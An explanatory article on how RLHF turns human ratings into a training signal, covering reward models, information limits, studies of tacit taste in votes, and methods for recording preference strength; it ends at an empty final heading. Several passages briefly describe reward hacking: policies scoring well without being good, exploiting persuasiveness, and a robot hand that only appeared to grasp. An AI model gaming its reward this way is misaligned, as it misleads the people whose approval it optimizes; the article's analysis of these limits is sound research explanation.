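# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback capture knowledge that the ratings do not express?

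## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Raters compare or score the outputs. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. The method became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and remains a standard step in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

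Developers use RLHF for goals that are easier to recognise than to define. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the method's roots to revealed preference theory in economics, which formalises the idea that an observer can learn what people want from what they do. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes the method as a response to problems that are hard to specify, since people often cannot express their preferences. RLHF therefore relies on ratings conveying more than raters could write down. How much more they convey depends on what the rater knows, how much of that knowledge affects the rating, and what the model had already learned.

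### From a base model to a trained one

Long before any rater sees an output, a neural network is pretrained on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, then other officeholders, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a Llama 3.1 model, gives the name and the dates in office and stops. Both models had learned the fact, and the further training, known as post-training, changed how the model used it in a response.

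Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the base model learns to imitate good answers to sample questions. OpenAI used about 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. RLHF comes next. The tuned model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters judge them.

Most often, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some projects instead ask raters to score a single answer from 1 to 5, or collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from ordinary users. The feedback signal is whatever the developers record from the rater and use in training. A choice between two answers is relative, so if both are wrong, the rater still picks the one that is less wrong.

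The developers next fit a reward model to these choices. They usually take the instruction-tuned language model and add a small output layer, so that it returns a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. To connect rewards with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

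where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. Only the difference counts, and adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Equal rewards give an even chance. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices that raters actually made look as probable as possible. For each pair, with $r_c$ the reward of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, the training procedure reduces the loss

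$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores answer A 1 point higher than answer B. The loss is about 0.31 if the rater also chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B, in which case training adjusts the rewards more. Over tens of thousands of pairs (InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts), any feature more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones will raise the reward, so training can pick up a standard that no rater ever stated.

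In the last step the reward model takes over from the raters. The model in training, now called the policy, answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the policy's answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from that starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and a larger $\beta$ increases the penalty for the same divergence. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimized strongly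 enough against it will produce answers that score well without being good. The penalty also keeps the policy close to what it learned before raters were involved.

One number arrives for the whole answer, however long it is. Nothing in it marks which sentence earned the reward.

### The main alternatives, and what raters still do

Several newer methods change one part of this procedure. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. AI feedback replaces the human rater with another model, an AI judge, which is sometimes given a list of written principles to apply. Rubric rewards divide quality into written criteria. An AI judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results into a score. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known solution,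 so they best suit mathematics and programming. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the judge. It adds that even a perfect check of correctness does not settle what else to reward, such as style or length.

None of these methods recovers knowledge that raters have but their ratings do not express. DPO learns from the same votes. An AI judge applies its own knowledge, which may be broader, instead of the rater's. A rubric contains only what someone could put into words, and an automatic check covers only what a program can test.

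Companies still use human ratings to train models, although AI judgements are much cheaper. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI judgement at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but has biases that repeat across the whole dataset. He reports that leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI data they use. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its post-training material. Google Cloud's *About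 preference tuning for Gemini models* describes how business customers can tune models on a small scale with pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, for preferences that are hard to define with labels.

### Four ways in which knowledge goes missing

Unexpressed knowledge is knowledge that is relevant to an output's quality but not explicit in the feedback signal. It can go missing in four ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

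Raters may show knowledge in their choices that they can't put into words. Most people can pick the better of two photographs of themselves in a second but would struggle to explain why. RLHF has its best chance with this kind of tacit knowledge, because a reward model can fit the pattern if a thousand votes follow the same standard, even though no single vote reveals the standard. Lambert also notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, so raters need less skill to vote than to write demonstrations.

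Raters could often explain their choices, but the form has no place for the explanation. A rater who prefers an answer for its accuracy, despite its tone, casts the same vote as one who likes the tone and never checked the accuracy. The vote also doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was. A more detailed form helps only if training uses the extra detail. Lambert describes an early interface at Anthropic that let raters add notes and mark their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the scale to a simple choice between answers before training the reward model.

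A rater can also have the right knowledge but lack the view, time or help to apply it. A plumber who would spot a bad joint at once can't see it in a photograph of the finished wall. Casper and colleagues call this partial observability. If the examples leave out part of what the model did or caused, the quality of an output depends partly on things the rater didn't see, and no reward model fitted to the ratings can recover that missing information. Too little time or attention can have the same effect even when everything is on the screen, and payment per example gives raters a reason to hurry. Under these conditions, the number of votes is a poor guide to how much information they contain. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats each vote as a binary message whose entropy, or unpredictability, may be high while it carries almost no information about the rater's considered judgement.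 For example, a vote decided by a fair coin toss has one full bit of entropy but contains none of the rater's knowledge.

Finally, the rater may lack the knowledge, even though other people or the pretrained model have it. A patient comparing two leaflets about a new medicine will probably prefer the clearer one, while a pharmacist would notice that it omits a dangerous interaction with a common drug. More time with the leaflets would not help the patient much. But the line between lacking help and lacking knowledge is not sharp. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries despite having unlimited time. Those evaluators may have lacked a skill, or they may have been able to recognise each error once somebody pointed to it. Finding out would require a further test that provides such help.

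### What labels can carry, and what the model brings

One argument that ratings cannot teach what raters do not know rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. For example, a photocopy of a photocopy may be cleaner or darker than the first copy, but it cannot restore a line that the first copy lost.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the theorem to human feedback. The analysis treats feedback as a chain from the target $U$ (what people truly want) to the rater's internal judgement $H$ and on to the recorded feedback $Y$, given a context $S$ that everyone can see. The inequality then reads

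$$I(U;Y \mid S) \;\le\; \min\{\,I(U;H \mid S),\; I(H;Y \mid S)\,\}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The narrower stage sets the limit. What the rater does not know or cannot see drops out between $U$ and $H$, and what the form has no room for drops out between $H$ and $Y$.

Cao derives from this a floor under the error of any learner. In the simplest case there are $M$ equally likely targets, and an answer is either right or wrong. If the feedback can carry at most $C$ bits about the target, the learner errs with probability at least

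$$1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}$$

With $M = 1{,}024$ possible targets, $\log_2 M$ is 10. If the feedback carries 4 bits, the error rate is at least 50%, whatever the algorithm. According to the paper, more labels alone cannot reduce the error rate below this minimum.

That conclusion assumes that the learner must work out each target from limited feedback about it. Many raters often judge the same thing. If their errors are independent, their combined judgements can contain far more information than any single judgement, as when a crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox comes close to the truth. If the raters share a misconception, further judgements add almost nothing to the first. The inequality limits the labels to what all the judgements jointly contain, which may be much more than one rater knows.

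The bound also covers only information that reaches the learner through the labels. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a mathematical review of how models learn from people's corrections to image labels, states the same bound for what a learner retains, on the condition that the calculation includes any other information the learner has that is related to the target. In one example of such information, two possible targets have the same labels at both positions that a teacher might mark, so neither label can distinguish them. But if the learner knows that the teacher marks one position under the first target and the other under the second, the teacher's choice of position identifies the target, and the label adds nothing. The review cautions that this convention is artificial and that the same inference is unjustified without a known or independently tested rule for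 how teachers choose.

For a language model, most of the other information comes from pretraining. The policy and reward model both start from a network that has already learned a great deal about medicine, law and manners, including much that a given rater never learned. Ratings can then select among things the model already represents. In the example with 1,024 targets, suppose pretraining has correctly narrowed the candidates to 16. Then $\log_2 M$ is 4, and the same 4 bits of feedback no longer make error unavoidable.

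A related view, which Lambert calls the elicitation interpretation of post-training, is that the base model already has the ability and post-training draws it out. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that differed almost entirely in post-training. But reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of computing power, and he expects elicitation to describe light post-training better than the heavy kind used for the most advanced models, where training can build new behaviour such as long chains of reasoning.

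Selection can also go wrong, because pretraining teaches the network a good deal about what pleases and persuades people. Casper and colleagues stress that the reward model learns from human approval, not from a true measure of quality, and that a policy can exploit the gap. If the better answer is also the more convincing one in every pair that raters see, their votes are equally consistent with judging by quality and judging by persuasiveness. The policy may then follow either standard on new prompts, depending on its pretraining and the details of the training run, and an experiment is needed to find out which.

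## Judgements of taste that people cannot put into words

The best evidence that ratings can carry knowledge raters don't state comes from judgements that people make easily but explain badly, such as which of two stories is more gripping. The idea predates RLHF for language models. In its best-known early demonstration, a robot learned to do a backflip from human feedback.

### A backflip taught by comparison

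In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train machines on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. In one test, they wanted the Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg, to do backflips, but they did not know how to write a reward that would teach it to.

A person watched pairs of video clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. A reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the difference between the two clips' total scores into a predicted choice, allowing for raters answering at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the robot learned to earn higher scores from the current reward model, and its attempts supplied new clips to compare. After 900 comparisons,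 made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, the feedback came to 900 bits. The policy started from random settings, so unlike a language model, it had no pretraining to draw on. Christiano and colleagues also stopped the simulator from ending an attempt when a robot fell over, because that would have hinted at the goal. Apart from the physics of the simulation, everything the robot learned about what makes a good flip came from the comparisons.

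The researchers rated the backflips themselves, and they understood the method and agreed on the aim. A reward for backflips is also hard but not impossible to write. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-coded one as a baseline. Raters could also see the whole backflip, whereas they could not see that the robot hand from the same 2017 project only seemed to grasp its ball.

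Programs sometimes learned more from the comparisons than from an official score. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, a program trained on the game's score made little progress because random driving rarely overtakes another car. Hired raters who had read a sentence or two about the task tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and a program trained on their choices did better.

### Programs, written criteria and votes

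The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in 1966 with the words "we can know more than we can tell". The backflip is a weak example of it, because anyone can say that the robot should jump, turn over backwards and land on its foot. The hard part was translating this into a formula over joint angles and speeds. To find out whether votes convey something that words do not, researchers need to compare written criteria with votes on the same judgements.

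Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did this on a large scale. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, which they turned into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, programming, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements are selections by editors or juries, votes or other reactions from a crowd, and verdicts such as a conference's decision to accept a paper. Only about 16 million of them are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest come from totals, such as the number of likes on a post.

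For most tasks, Spangher and colleagues trained three predictors of which texts people had favoured:

- The program-only predictor sees the results of automatic checks, for instance whether a software patch passes its tests or how a story's paragraphs are structured.
- The criteria-based predictor sees those results and also scores for written criteria. A language model acts as the judge, reading each text and marking it against statements such as, for fiction, that the rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud.
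- The full model is a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained directly on the texts and the recorded choices. Spangher and colleagues trained it with and without the criteria scores and used whichever version did better.

The program-only predictor corresponds to verifiable rewards, the criteria-based one to rubric rewards, and the full model to the reward model in RLHF.

They measure each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen text that people did not favour. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One task uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt, and asks which stories received many upvotes. There the program-only predictor reaches 0.609, the criteria-based predictor 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Subtracting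 the 0.5 that guessing would achieve gives the articulated share:

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5}=\frac{0.165}{0.292}\approx 57\%$$

Spangher and colleagues call the other 43% the articulability gap. It is a share of what the full model can predict, which is only part of what readers like. Differences in AUC do not measure amounts of information, so the researchers repeated the analysis in bits. The tasks' shares ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93).

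### Spurious cues and missing criteria

The gap would be misleading if the full model had learned cues unrelated to a story's quality, or if the written criteria were poorly chosen.

To look for spurious cues, Spangher and colleagues scrambled the words of each text, because a criterion that still works on scrambled text must depend on length or vocabulary. They also checked whether each criterion still predicted people's choices among texts of the same length, period or topic, and asked a language model whether each feature reflected the quality of the work or the circumstances in which it appeared. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the procedure detected this cue.

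The researchers deleted some cues from the texts, such as signatures and web addresses. If a cue was very common, they compared only texts that shared it, and they statistically subtracted the effects of the remaining cues. For the Reddit stories, they subtracted the effects of 70 cues, including choppy paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. The full model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737. If the criteria-based predictor's AUC stays at 0.665, the articulated share rises from 57% to about 70%.

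This subtraction may go too far. If longer stories are better on average, removing the effect of length also removes some real quality. In another check, Spangher and colleagues gave the criteria-based predictor the spurious cues too, and adding the full model's score still raised the AUC by 0.099.

Timing is a bigger worry, because a story posted early has longer to collect votes. A predictor that used only the stories' posting times and order reached 0.829, higher than the full model. When the researchers added timing to the list of cues, the remaining gap fell from 0.097 to 0.037. When they instead compared only stories from similar points in the posting order, the gap shrank less, by about 30%. Some gap remains either way, but its size depends heavily on the method.

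Of the 13 tasks that went through the full subtraction, only three left the full model ahead of the written criteria: story upvotes, citations of research papers, and whether a US agency agreed with a public comment on a proposed rule, though the lead in the agency task was within the noise. Spangher and colleagues consider the other ten results uninformative because the subtraction is deliberately harsh. That is a reasonable reading, but it means the claim of a gap in every field depends on milder corrections.

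The written criteria came from automatic discovery methods, which also drew on 53,413 criteria collected from published rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. To estimate what the search had missed, the researchers borrowed a technique from ecology called capture–recapture. Ecologists estimate how many species remain unseen from how often a survey still turns up new ones. If the last round of searching improved the AUC by $G$, and a fraction $\mu$ of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should add no more than about

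$$G\cdot\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If the last round added 0.003 and 40% of its proposals were new, the estimate is 0.003 × 0.4/0.6, or 0.002. The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first, so the estimate needs an extra allowance for any rare exception.

When Spangher and colleagues stopped their searches at earlier rounds, the estimate correctly bounded what the later rounds found. But they also ran other discovery programs, and adding those programs' criteria improved the predictor by more than the estimate on ten of thirteen tasks. The formula can be used to estimate what continuing the same search would add, but a different author might still write better criteria. No expert in any of the seven fields wrote a rubric for the study.

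The researchers also tried better prompts for the judge, stronger judges and more flexible ways of combining the scores, but none of these closed the gap. Two people then read texts that the full model rated highly and the criteria-based predictor did not. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a fresh idea, but found these qualities hard to describe further. A language model also wrote new criteria from examples where the two predictors differed most, but these criteria added nothing for the stories.

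In another experiment, a language model described each story in about 60 words without seeing the votes, and the researchers trained a predictor on the descriptions and the votes. The predictor kept 77% of the full model's advantage over the written criteria. In a smaller test, plot summaries with no evaluative language worked about as well. A few sentences could therefore capture most of what readers responded to in a story. It was harder to write down how much each feature mattered to readers, which the predictor learned from the votes.

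### Differences between fields and between judges

The articulated share varies widely. The figures below are AUCs from Spangher and colleagues before cues are statistically subtracted. The last column uses the same formula as for the stories.

| Judgement | Programs only | With written criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes on Reddit | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
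| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Joke upvotes on Reddit | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Agency replies to public comments | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Accepted answers to mathematics questions | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Placement on news homepages | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

Written criteria fall furthest short of the full model in predicting judgements of fiction and academic peer review. Programs can check little of what makes a joke work, but written criteria such as misdirection capture most of what the full model predicts about jokes. This success surprised the researchers, who had expected jokes to be hard to explain. But the language model that applies the criteria also uses its own knowledge. One of the strongest criteria for jokes is "virality", which a person would struggle to assess but a language model may be able to guess from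 everything it has read.

The articulated share depends on how people make a judgement as well as on the field. Within fiction, it is 57% for upvotes, but there is no gap for an editors' list of the year's best stories. Editors may have to defend their choices, which would favour reasons they can state. All three predictors also do poorly on that list, so there is little predictable preference to divide into articulated and unarticulated parts.

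Across 28 tasks, the gap tends to be larger where more people take part in each judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Spangher and colleagues connect this with what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, norms that a group holds collectively and keeps changing, so that no member could write them all down. The evidence for that explanation is thin. The tasks with many judges are mostly crowd votes, while those with few are mostly decisions by editors and officials, and the two kinds differ in many other ways. For upvotes and citations, the number of people taking part is also what the predictors try to predict. Spangher and colleagues call the association modest and say that it leaves most of the variation between tasks unexplained.

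When the criteria-based predictor and the full model disagreed about which of two papers was more highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. This ratio only restates the gap between their AUCs, because an AUC is the share of pairs of papers that a predictor ranks correctly. In a better test, each predictor chose the best of several stories written for the same prompt. Over 523 prompts, the full model chose a highly upvoted story 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the criteria-based predictor and 54% for a random pick.

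Citations and stories also differ in where the unstated knowledge came from. Spangher and colleagues asked their AI judge directly whether each paper would be highly cited, without giving it criteria or training it on citation counts. Its answers reached an AUC of 0.835, most of the way to the full model's, so much of the full model's knowledge about citations was available without that training, although the judge may have memorized some of the papers during pretraining. On the same kind of question about the stories, the judge's AUC was only 0.607, below that of the written criteria. The full model therefore learned a good deal from the votes on stories that the judge could not supply.

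### What choosing by rubric gives up

Good written criteria are enough for some tasks. But when a rubric leaves out much of what readers value, a policy trained on it may improve on every criterion while losing some of those unwritten qualities.

To look for judgements of taste that people cannot put into words, Spangher and colleagues had three language models write stories under six sets of instructions, and added stories that people had written for the same prompts. For each prompt, they took the story that the criteria-based predictor ranked first and the story that the full model ranked first, and checked where the other ranked it. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based predictor ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with top marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model ranked first a first-person account without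 dialogue, with top marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff. Each ranked the other's first choice about tenth out of 22.

Across 402 story prompts, the stories that the full model scored highest were 26 percentile points above their pool's average on the written criteria. The stories that scored highest on the written criteria were 22 points above average when scored by the full model. Selecting by the written criteria therefore lost slightly more of the unstated preference than selecting by the full model lost of the stated one. The difference was similar for jokes, and there was none for answers to mathematics questions.

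No person judged these pools, so the comparison can't show which top-ranked stories readers would have enjoyed more. The criteria-based predictor ranked a human-written story first in 74% of the pools and the full model did so in 55%, a difference that could favour either one. The evidence that rubrics miss unstated preferences is stronger for the real stories, where readers' votes provide an independent check.

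### From found votes to trained models

The judgements in CreativePreferences come from people upvoting what they enjoyed and citing what they used, not from ratings collected to train a model. Spangher and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that asking people to compare outputs is more artificial, and that people under observation tend to fall back on preferences they can state. If so, paid raters' votes would contain less tacit knowledge than Reddit readers' votes, and the study's gaps would overstate what RLHF can pick up. They did not test this with paid raters.

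Taste also takes many votes to learn. A predictor trained on 6,000 stories reached an AUC of 0.714, and one trained on nearly 77,000 reached 0.802. InstructGPT's reward model had fewer than half as many prompts, across all the subjects it covered, as the second predictor had stories. What the full model learns can go out of date. When it was trained only on jokes from before 2019, its lead over the written criteria on later jokes fell from 0.060 to 0.007, though part of that drop may come from having fewer training examples. For peer review, the lead hardly changed.

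Spangher and colleagues trained predictors but did not train a policy. A reward model that ranks existing stories well can still reward bad ones once a policy is optimized against it. The backflip experiment went from comparisons to a trained policy, but the standard was one that people could describe. Together, the two studies make it plausible that RLHF can transmit an unstated taste, but neither shows the whole process.

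The researchers also do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. The gap that remains after they ruled out other explanations is a difference between two predictors, and it depends on the judge, the criteria and whoever wrote the criteria.

### Experts explained by a language model

A study of mathematics tutoring shows more clearly how much depends on the writer. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which a pupil aged about six to eleven makes a mistake and a tutor replies. Each mistake has one reply from a novice and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow.

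They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave each group different guidance and had each person reply to five new mistakes. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and care. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. Those with the experts' guide scored 0.43 below, and those with the steps drawn from the conversations did about as well as the experts. When GPT-4o wrote its steps without seeing any conversations, they helped no more than the experts' guide. The further improvement therefore came from what the experts did in the conversations, which they had not fully conveyed when asked to explain it.

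The advantage over the experts' guide was mainly in tone, as novices wrote more caring replies but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's second step told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, whereas the experts' guide listed encouragement among ten possible strategies. Acknowledging effort is well-known teaching advice. In a parallel test where GPT-4o wrote the replies, a general tip sheet from a college website did as well overall as GPT-4o's steps, though it led to less useful replies. Language models did most of the scoring, but eight experienced tutors who rated 40 of the replies ranked them in broadly the same order. The approach also needs a capable model, since steps written by the older Claude 3 Haiku gave no benefit.

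For tutoring, then, some of the knowledge that looked tacit could be put into words, but the people who had it had not done so. The same may be true of part of the gap in CreativePreferences, but language models had already done much of the articulating there, and the full model still did better on the Reddit stories. Cho and colleagues also worked from experts' replies, which are more informative than votes because they show what an expert would do, not only which of the available options the expert would choose.

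## What one vote between two answers records

A model could learn readers' taste from the votes on Reddit stories because it could look for patterns across tens of thousands of stories. But a single vote does not record how much better the chosen answer was or how closely the rater looked at either one. Without that information, training can go wrong even when every rater knows the subject and votes honestly.

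### Winning most comparisons but losing on total value

Suppose a model can answer tax questions in a brief style or a careful one. On two of three questions, the brief answer is 1 point better because it is easier to read. On the third, it is 10 points worse because it leaves out a deadline.

| Question | Brief | Careful | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | Brief |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Brief |
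| 3 | 0 | 10 | Careful |
| Total | 12 | 20 | |

The brief style wins two of the three comparisons, yet the careful style is worth 8 points more overall. If the careful answer to question 3 scored only 1, the rater would make the same three choices, but the brief style would be worth more, by 12 points to 11. A training method that uses only the choices must pick the same style in both cases, so it gets one wrong.

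Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use the same argument in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to prove that no method can always find the better model from choices alone. They imagine two people who agree about every pair of answers but disagree about how much each prompt matters. These two people vote identically but want different models.

The tax model could avoid the problem by answering the first two questions briefly and the third carefully, but only if it can tell in advance which questions involve a deadline. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study what happens when a model can't. They treat post-training as learning which strategy from pretraining to use for each question, and assume that there are far more possible questions than the model can tell apart. They also assume ideal votes, with a rater who never errs and developers who can ask for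 as many comparisons as they like, including new ones during training.

Even so, for any pretrained model and any training method, there is some assignment of values to answers for which the trained policy falls far short. If the model has $m$ strategies, then

$$\frac{\text{average value of the best reachable policy}}{\text{average value of the trained policy}} \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{m}$$

where $c$ is a constant. With 100 times as many strategies, the guaranteed shortfall is 10 times as large. The proof borrows from the theory of elections, with questions as the voters and strategies as the candidates. A ballot that only ranks the candidates can't show that one voter cares intensely about the result while the others hardly mind.

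This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real tasks resemble the tax example. There is some evidence that training sacrifices some prompts for others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Zhao and colleagues think that the problem is most serious for reasoning, where a useful habit can lose most comparisons. In their example, strategy A scores 1, 1 and 0 on three questions, B scores 0, 0 and 1, and C scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. C is never the best on any single question but has the highest total, 2.3, against 2 for A and 1 for B. If each strategy instead gets two points for coming first on a question and one for coming second, A comes first with 4 points, ahead of C with 3 and B with 2. This scoring rule is called the Borda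 count, and earlier work had shown that standard RLHF ranks options the same way when the model can't distinguish the questions.

Backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck and correct its own steps, may be such a habit. It makes many answers longer without improving them and corrects a few. Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the judge, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of the pairs, both with the rating instructions used for InstructGPT and with a much shorter instruction. That choice is sensible for any one of those pairs, but favouring direct answers would do harm on other questions, where rechecking would have caught a mistake. The researchers did not ask human raters or train a policy on these judgements. Developers who already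 know that backtracking helps can also tell raters to reward it.

### When inconsistent votes reveal preference strength

So far the rater has always picked the better answer. Real raters are less consistent, and under the Bradley–Terry model they pick the better answer more often when the gap between the two is larger. If a point on the raters' scale is a unit of reward, the brief answer should win about 73% of votes when it is 1 point better, and the careful answer should win about 99.995% when it is 10 points better. With enough votes, a developer can calculate the differences of 1 and 10 from these percentages and then add up the totals correctly.

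At a difference of 7, about one vote in 1,100 goes to the worse answer, and at 10, about one in 22,000. Distinguishing between such large differences would take thousands of votes on a single pair, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one vote per pair. A reward model must therefore estimate the strength of each preference from votes on other pairs that it treats as similar.

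The percentages can also measure importance poorly. Almost everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over an otherwise identical one with a mistake, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice if they could tell which was which. Whitfill and Slocum use this comparison to show that Bradley–Terry can give a trivial improvement and a vital one the same weight.

Working backwards also requires knowing how people's inconsistency depends on the difference in value. Zhao and colleagues consider a variant of the Bradley–Terry model in which the probability of choosing A is

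$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{u_A}{u_A+u_B}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the values of the two answers. If the values are 0.8 and 0.4, A wins two-thirds of the votes. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, A also wins two-thirds, although the difference is 40 times smaller. Zhao and colleagues prove that training on votes of this kind can still produce a policy far worse than the best one available. Since the votes alone rarely show which formula is right, a developer who relies on inconsistency to measure preference strength is relying on an assumption about the raters.

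### Asking how much better an answer is

Raters could instead state how strong their preferences are. According to Zhao and colleagues, even a little of this information can help a lot. An earlier result in voting theory shows that, for a single election with $m$ candidates, a number of scored judgements proportional to $(\log m)^2$ is enough to keep the shortfall below a factor that does not depend on $m$. The scores might simply be flags on especially bad answers. In the tax example, one flag on the answer that omitted the deadline could change which style the model chooses.

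Scores are hard to compare, however, because one rater's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five raters gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers and reported that this took about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers rescaled each rater's amounts to make them comparable. The amount for one pair, in which the worse answer was just a spreadsheet error message, was almost 50 times the amount for a pair of adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

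To test whether the amounts help, the researchers set up a situation much like the tax example. Two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could also judge which model they preferred as a whole. In 90% of 401 such cases, training with the amounts favoured the model the rater preferred, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and in those, training with the amounts usually favoured the rater's choice.

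They then trained a language model, Mistral-7B, on the full dataset. The version trained with amounts produced the preferred answer about as often as the DPO version (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better when each test pair counted in proportion to its amount (56.7% against 52.8%), while the DPO version did better on pairs that differed mainly in style (66.7% against 55.6%). The amounts therefore shifted the model's successes towards the pairs that raters considered important, as information about preference strength should, but didn't make it better overall at predicting what people like.

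Companies have tried simpler versions. Lambert describes how Meta used preference strength in training the reward model for Llama 2, by changing the loss to

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r-m)}}$$

where $m$ is now a margin that depends on how much better the rater thought the chosen answer was. If the raters' scores were 5 and 2, the margin could be 3, and the chosen answer's reward would then have to be 3 points higher before the loss fell to the level that equal rewards would give without a margin. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, having found that it helped less as training grew.

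One weakness of this approach is that someone must assign numerical values to the labels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the levels equally by default, so the third level counts three times as much as the first. But a rater who ticks "much better" may mean three times as much as "slightly better" or thirty times as much. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, and includes instructions for a language model to make them. This avoids a numerical scale but requires a harder judgement that involves four answers.

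### Close pairs and hidden differences

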